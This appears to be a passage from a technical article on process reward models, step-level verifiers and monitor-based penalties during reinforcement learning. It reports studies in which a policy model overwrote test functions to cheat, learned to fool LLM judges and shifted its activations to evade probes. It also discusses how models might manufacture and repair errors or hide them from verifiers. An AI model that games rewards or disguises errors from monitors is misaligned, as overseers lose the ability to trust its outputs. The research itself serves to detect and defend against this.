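| Score for the whole trace | Error, then repair (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | Right at once (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest step | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.90 |
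| Sum | 1.90 | 1.80 |

Yang and colleagues used the last step's score to choose the best of several responses, so an earlier error might not affect the choice once it was repaired. Summing the step scores gives a response with a repaired error a higher total, because the repair adds a step. Averaging them keeps some of the penalty for the error, but padding the response with ten more correct steps would raise the mean from 0.63 to 0.84. Crediting each step with its own score avoids these problems.

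Some designs deliberately remove the penalty for repaired errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes deleting retracted steps and judging only the reasoning that remains in use. This is a sensible way to decide whether the final answer is well supported, but it lets a model make and repair an error without losing any reward.

A flat penalty for every change discourages repair, but the penalty for an error doesn't have the same effect, because it applies whether or not the model repairs the error. It can still discourage the model from admitting errors if the verifier detects some of them only when the model points them out. If the verifier catches 60% of unadmitted errors and all admitted ones, admitting an error raises the expected penalty from 60% to 100% of the full amount. A model might then correct a number silently, or hedge a claim so that the verifier doesn't mark it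 as an error.

### Relabelling steps that were later repaired

A verifier can learn to mark a step as wrong even when a later step repairs it only if its training data does the same. The usual shortcut for labelling steps, sampling continuations from each one, loses that mark whenever a continuation repairs the error. The January 2026 paper *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* has a language model read each successful continuation and check whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If so, that success no longer counts in the step's favour.

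Suppose eight continuations follow "17 × 6 = 92", and three reach 102 by going back to correct the product. The usual method labels the step right because at least one continuation succeeded. Relabelling counts those three as failures too, so all eight fail and the step is labelled wrong. If one continuation had switched to 102 without mentioning the correction, the check might have missed it and left the step labelled right.

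A further stage trains the verifier repeatedly, replacing a step's label with the verifier's own score when the two differ by more than a set threshold. This is meant to fix the opposite mistake, where a right step was labelled wrong because the continuations failed later. The table shows results for a verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ProcessBench columns give the average F1 score, then the verifier's accuracy on flawed and on correct MATH solutions. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate model when the verifier picked the best of that model's eight answers.

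| Training of the verifier | Average F1 | Flawed MATH solutions | Correct MATH solutions | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 30.4 | 21.5 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| With relabelling | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| With relabelling and repeated training | 57.4 | 55.2 | 79.8 | 75.9 |

On MATH, nearly all the improvement came from recognising flawed solutions, which is what removing false credit should achieve. In one example, a solution included the false claim that 481 (13 × 37) is prime. Relabelling lowered the verifier's score for that step from 88.9 to 42.6, and repeated training lowered it further to 35.8.

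The labels also matched human judgments more closely. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, their F1 score rose by 3 to 16 points, depending on the model that generated the data, but about three labels in ten were still wrong.

The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8% accuracy, almost the same as using the best verifier. ProcessBench also doesn't test whether a verifier still marks a step as wrong after seeing it corrected. And the verifier never served as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit the verifier's remaining mistakes.

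### What happens to judges during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. A monitor, either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge, checked for cheating, and the outputs it flagged lost reward. They ran each setting ten times, and in most runs with a basic monitor, the model was still cheating at the end.

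The model learned to write cheats that the judge was less likely to catch. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of cheating outputs without a monitor and in 29% with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. These features were weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so they explain only a small part of its failure.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time but made their mistakes at random. These simulated monitors matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to learn. Four language models performed similarly as judges before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. The policy's final coding performance was 19.4% with the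 best of the four and 12.7% with the standard judge.

Checking the results with a different judge gave limited protection. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Probes failed differently. The policy first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, then changed its internal activations so that the probe gave lower scores. A developer who wants to look for manufactured errors with a probe therefore has good reason to keep it out of the reward.

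A developer can screen flagged outputs, leaving them out of the update, instead of penalising them. Wong and colleagues found that screening prevented the change in activations, but the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Screening with judges gave no benefit. Stronger penalties reduced cheating more but raised the risk that the policy would mainly learn to evade the monitor. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers.

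Penalties performed better in an earlier benchmark from 2025, which used the same coding loophole but only three runs per setting. Cheating exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and in one with penalties. A probe penalty eliminated cheating, perhaps because the probe had been trained on examples of that loophole, whereas the standard probe in the 2026 study had not. The monitors' accuracy still fell by about 16 points over the runs in which cheating became common. In one of these runs, the responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses.

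### How far the coding results apply

In the coding experiments, researchers could check any output by running the real tests, so they could measure a monitor's accuracy and train probes on labelled cheats. No such check can show whether an error in a single trace was manufactured, so a developer can't easily tell whether a judge is accurate at the start or becoming less accurate. Wong and colleagues also trained one small model without written reasoning, so their monitors never had to judge an error and its repair within a long trace.

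One of their recommendations, using easier problems, may even make manufactured errors more common. Easier problems reduced cheating from 100% of unmonitored runs to 60%, because the policy could earn more reward by solving them. But a policy can only manufacture errors on problems it can solve, so easier problems would give it more chances to do so.

The broader finding about pressure probably carries over, since it wasn't limited to code. When the model was rewarded for including many facts in biographies, a basic judge did not reduce invented facts. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, cut them by 86 points. In medical chat, a similarly improved judge reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 23 points without lowering performance.

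### Should training penalise what a judge flags?

Those results are the best argument for a penalty. A judge only has to be accurate enough that manufacturing errors no longer raises the average reward. Suppose a manufactured error earns 0.25 more reward than a right start, and a flag subtracts 0.5. If the judge flags 80% of manufactured errors and 5% of right starts, the average penalty is 0.375 larger for a manufactured error than for a right start, which outweighs the 0.25 gain.

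The objection to this approach is that the judge must keep catching manufactured errors. In this example, making an error increases the expected reward again once the catch rate falls below 55%. The policy could lower the catch rate by making errors in difficult steps instead of trivial sums, or by waiting longer before repairing them, so that they look natural. Wang and colleagues expect a similar response if developers penalise high TRACE scores. No published experiment has tested whether policies adapt this way with manufactured errors.

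A judge that flags all repaired errors equally would be harder to evade in this way, but it would work much like a smaller correction bonus, which needs no judge. A judge is therefore more useful for finding suspicious traces to study closely. If its scores stay out of the reward, training does not directly reward the policy for disguising its errors. If developers do penalise what it flags, they still need first-attempt accuracy from a matched run as an outside check, because even errors that look natural lower it.
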